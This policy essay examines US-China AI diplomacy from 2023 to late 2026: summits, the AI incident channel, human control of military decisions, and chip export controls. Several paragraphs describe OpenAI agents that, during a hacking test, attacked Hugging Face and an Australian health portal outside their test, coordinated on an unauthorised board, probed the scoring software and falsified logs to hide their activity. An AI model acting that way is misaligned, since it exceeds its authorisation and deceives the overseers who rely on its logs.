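The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best evidence against the worry that agreements to prevent accidents replace more ambitious ones. It is hard to find anyone in power in 1972 who was ready to shrink either fleet because of the collisions, so there was no more ambitious agreement to replace. After the *Walker* incidents, Ford had considered letting American captains shoot. If AI accidents between the United States and China provoked the same response, leaving them unregulated would be more likely to cause a war than a pause.

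## What shared concern has produced between Washington and Beijing since 2023

In November 2023, American and Chinese leaders first agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI. Over the next three years their governments promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting accidents, but none of these commitments limits what AI laboratories may build.

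### From California to Lima

Early that November both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain, which warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks later President Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials would discuss the risks. They announced no joint pledge to keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons, though press reports before the meeting had predicted one.

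The officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department staff led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides never held a second round. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite Geneva as a reason to send senior officials and technical experts together next time. They also recommend keeping export controls off the agenda. That might prevent another quarrel, but export controls are probably what Beijing most wants to discuss.

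Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, a year after Woodside, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' official accounts of the meeting include this agreement and a promise to develop military AI prudently. The United States had adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022, so Biden made no concession. The agreement was a bigger step for China, which two months earlier had declined to endorse principles on military AI that about 60 countries accepted in Seoul.

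The promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and neither can check what the other has installed. Generals could also accept the promise easily, since a commander does not want a nuclear weapon that fires without orders.

Donald Trump returned to office two months later. The first official AI dialogue with China of his presidency was not due until September 2026, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters.

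### The Beijing summit and the summer's incidents

On the eve of Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), which argues that new models had given the two governments a shared fear. Mythos and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned that criminals or enemies could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale.

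Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced on May 19 that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Both sides were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Rivals can discuss that danger fairly comfortably because neither has to accuse the other or admit that its own laboratories might lose control of an AI system.

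That second possibility became harder to ignore in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI thought it had isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

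Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. This case was more troubling for diplomats because the victim was a foreign government. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. If the portal had been China's, officials in Beijing might well have taken the intrusion for American espionage.

These incidents fell short of a full loss of control, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents in the Hugging Face attack once it learned what they had done. But no one had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test.

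### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the official Chinese list of results in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh item establishes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

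The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words. Neither government explained what would count as an incident, how quickly one side would have to report it, or which office would respond.

The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology either. According to the White House, both leaders had decided to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

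Trump and Xi also had different purposes. Before the summit Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should ensure AI always stayed under human control, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had agreed to share warnings about AI but showed no wish to develop it more slowly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

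### Whether the incidents or trade produced the deal

The dates suggest that the July attack on Hugging Face did not prompt the planned talks between the two governments. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on July 20, and the next day Reuters reported, citing five people who knew of the plans, that officials would hold the dialogue in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) also presents the talks as a continuation of the May agreement.

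Trade diplomacy explains the timing better. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi arrived. The same summit produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the two countries extended their trade truce by two months. An AI channel was easy to add to such a package because it required no tariff cut, no soybean purchases and no change by any company.

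Yet trade cannot explain why the governments chose a channel for incidents in particular. Events over the summer probably influenced that choice. The fears reported in May were about people misusing AI. By late September, Bessent was naming uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject for future talks, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, so Trump and Xi did not improvise it.

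This evidence is circumstantial. Governments often begin with a hotline because it requires so little of them, and Washington and Beijing already had reasons to want one for cyberattacks because of Mythos. Without the July attack, the two countries would almost certainly still have held talks in September, though they might have announced a vaguer result.

### Who negotiates

Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, describes him as the main American official responsible for relations with China and says that he met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue. He Lifeng is also Xi's chief trade negotiator. Unlike the delegations in Geneva, both men have their leaders' confidence and deal with each other regularly. But neither commands troops or runs an agency that mainly tests AI models.

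According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the practical difficulty is that each country needs an institution that can judge a model's capabilities, agree with its counterpart on when a risk becomes serious, and has enough authority to keep its promises. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to end with several modest arrangements instead of one treaty.

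The two militaries are holding separate talks. The Chinese list adds, below its eight numbered items, that they will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". A working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3 for the first time since the summit. Cynthia Karras, a civilian Pentagon official, represented the United States, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented the PLA. They discussed ways to exchange information quickly in a crisis, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post and does not mention AI.

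More senior officers have met too. In August Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, and General Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, held talks in Canada. It was the first in-person meeting between holders of those posts in two years. If a malfunctioning AI system set off a clash near Taiwan, these two commanders would probably hear of it before Bessent did.

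The Pentagon and the PLA have no role in the AI dialogue, according to public accounts. One advantage is that a channel run by economic officials might survive the next time China cuts off military contacts, as it has repeatedly done over Taiwan. But the people discussing how to keep AI under control have no authority over the forces that will use it in war. A collapse of the trade truce could also damage Bessent's channel as easily as a dispute over Taiwan could damage the military one.

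### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share their best methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. These aims are more specific than anything in the September statements. The American government had little experience to share, since it had announced its own reviews of new models only in August.

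According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, Bessent said that he had no illusions about the competition between the two countries and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would carry the dialogue forward. Trump and Xi met there on November 19, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. He and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. The account mentions no agreement about military decisions.

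The next day Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that there was one. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contained it, so its meaning depends on what he said, and he described it in three ways:

- people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved

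The first version would apply whenever a drone chose a target. The third would allow a general to order an offensive on Monday and leave the drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the week. It would also allow drones like Ukraine's that keep flying after being jammed. A Chinese official could accept the third version and truthfully deny having agreed to the first.

*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi would introduce some "joint guardrails" and, in the same appearance, that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent saw no contradiction, saying that the United States had to stay ahead in AI and that its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, while keeping people involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that a country can compete in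 AI and keep people involved in military operations, but that involvement does not limit how powerful the systems become.

Trump and Xi also discussed limiting the growth of nuclear arsenals, Bessent said. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev did not sign a treaty to destroy any missiles until 1987.

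If the AI exchange that both governments had promised for November took place, it seems to have been part of the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government has published an agenda, participant list or result for a separate session.

### What the incident channel still needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the most likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent entering websites or other systems in either country without permission. He thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. Neither step is complete, and no American federal law specifically requires such reporting.

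The Hugging Face attack shows why Triolo starts with the companies. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have known about the attack for days before anyone in Washington could explain that it was an accident. A working telephone line would not have helped much, because American officials would have had nothing accurate to say, and an honest denial would later have looked like a lie.

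Other specialists would set a higher threshold than Triolo's example suggests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold would protect company secrets and keep officials from receiving more reports than they can handle, but it would also exclude most early warnings, including some break-ins that did little damage but looked like spying.

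Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if either kind affects the control of nuclear weapons. But officials may not know at first whether they are dealing with an accident or an attack, as the players in RAND's exercise about Los Angeles discovered. If both sides reserved a channel for accidents, officials might not know whether to use it in the first hours, when they would need it most.

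Liu Chong, of a Chinese think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, wants the two countries to agree on a shared vocabulary for AI risks before they try to set red lines. Shared definitions would help because governments that use different names for the technology could easily disagree about whether an agent had "escaped", and an agreement that depended on that word could then fail when one of them invoked it.

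The understanding about military decisions has the same problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. He supports keeping people in charge, but warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to them, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If an AI system reports that a missile is about to hit a ship and gives the captain 20 seconds to approve a counterattack, the captain is involved but has no time to do anything except agree. Liao says the two countries still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Writing them would let officers identify the decisions that need more than a person's formal approval.

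Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the relationship will allow the talks to achieve much more than they did in September. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit. McGuire still sees some value in a dialogue that helps each government understand the risks and builds a little confidence.

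Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for now for the two countries discussing how each sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. That aim may fit the situation better than seeking joint limits, because each government can take the most useful step for an incident channel alone, by requiring its companies to report incidents.

### What continued

| Date in 2026 | Talks | Competition |
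|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Summit ends with a dialogue and an incident channel | – |
| September 30 | – | Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command |
| November 2–3 | Military working group meets in Washington | – |
| November 16 | – | Washington tightens access to advanced chips |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | – |
| November 20 | Bessent reports the understanding on military decisions | Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" |

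Nothing the two governments have agreed to since 2023 requires companies to delay AI models or armed forces to delay weapons. The Pentagon rejected a slowdown two days before the September summit ended and announced its new command five days after the summit. The PLA has shown no sign of changing its plans to use AI in command and in uncrewed weapons. Frudd reports that Congress has not passed either of the two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human judgement and accountability as American forces adopt AI. No treaty or new American law supports the Shenzhen understanding.

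Talks may have prevented some acceleration of the arms race, though nobody can observe this. A Chinese general who is told that the July attack was an accident has less reason to demand a similar weapon, but only if he believes the explanation. The channel meant for such explanations has no public procedures yet.

The chip rules are the measure most likely to slow either country down, and Washington adopted them without Beijing's consent. The rule of November 16 restricts Chinese companies from renting time on advanced chips in other countries and adds scrutiny to exports to several countries. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so the department that leads the talks on shared risks also helped to draft the latest attempt to hold China back. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports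 Bessent as saying that the most advanced chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese firms have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own. He thinks those firms are many years behind, but if he is wrong, the rules may only have sped up their work on their own chips.

Fear of the rival produced these rules, and they have made the talks harder. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, and Beijing can restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Xi was friendly in Shenzhen because Trump is his best hope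 of stopping further controls. If she is right, Beijing may be interested in the AI dialogue as much because of chips as because of runaway agents, and it could lose interest if Washington keeps adding controls.

The trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December. Both dates are part of the trade schedule, and the two governments have not announced a date for the next round of talks on AI.
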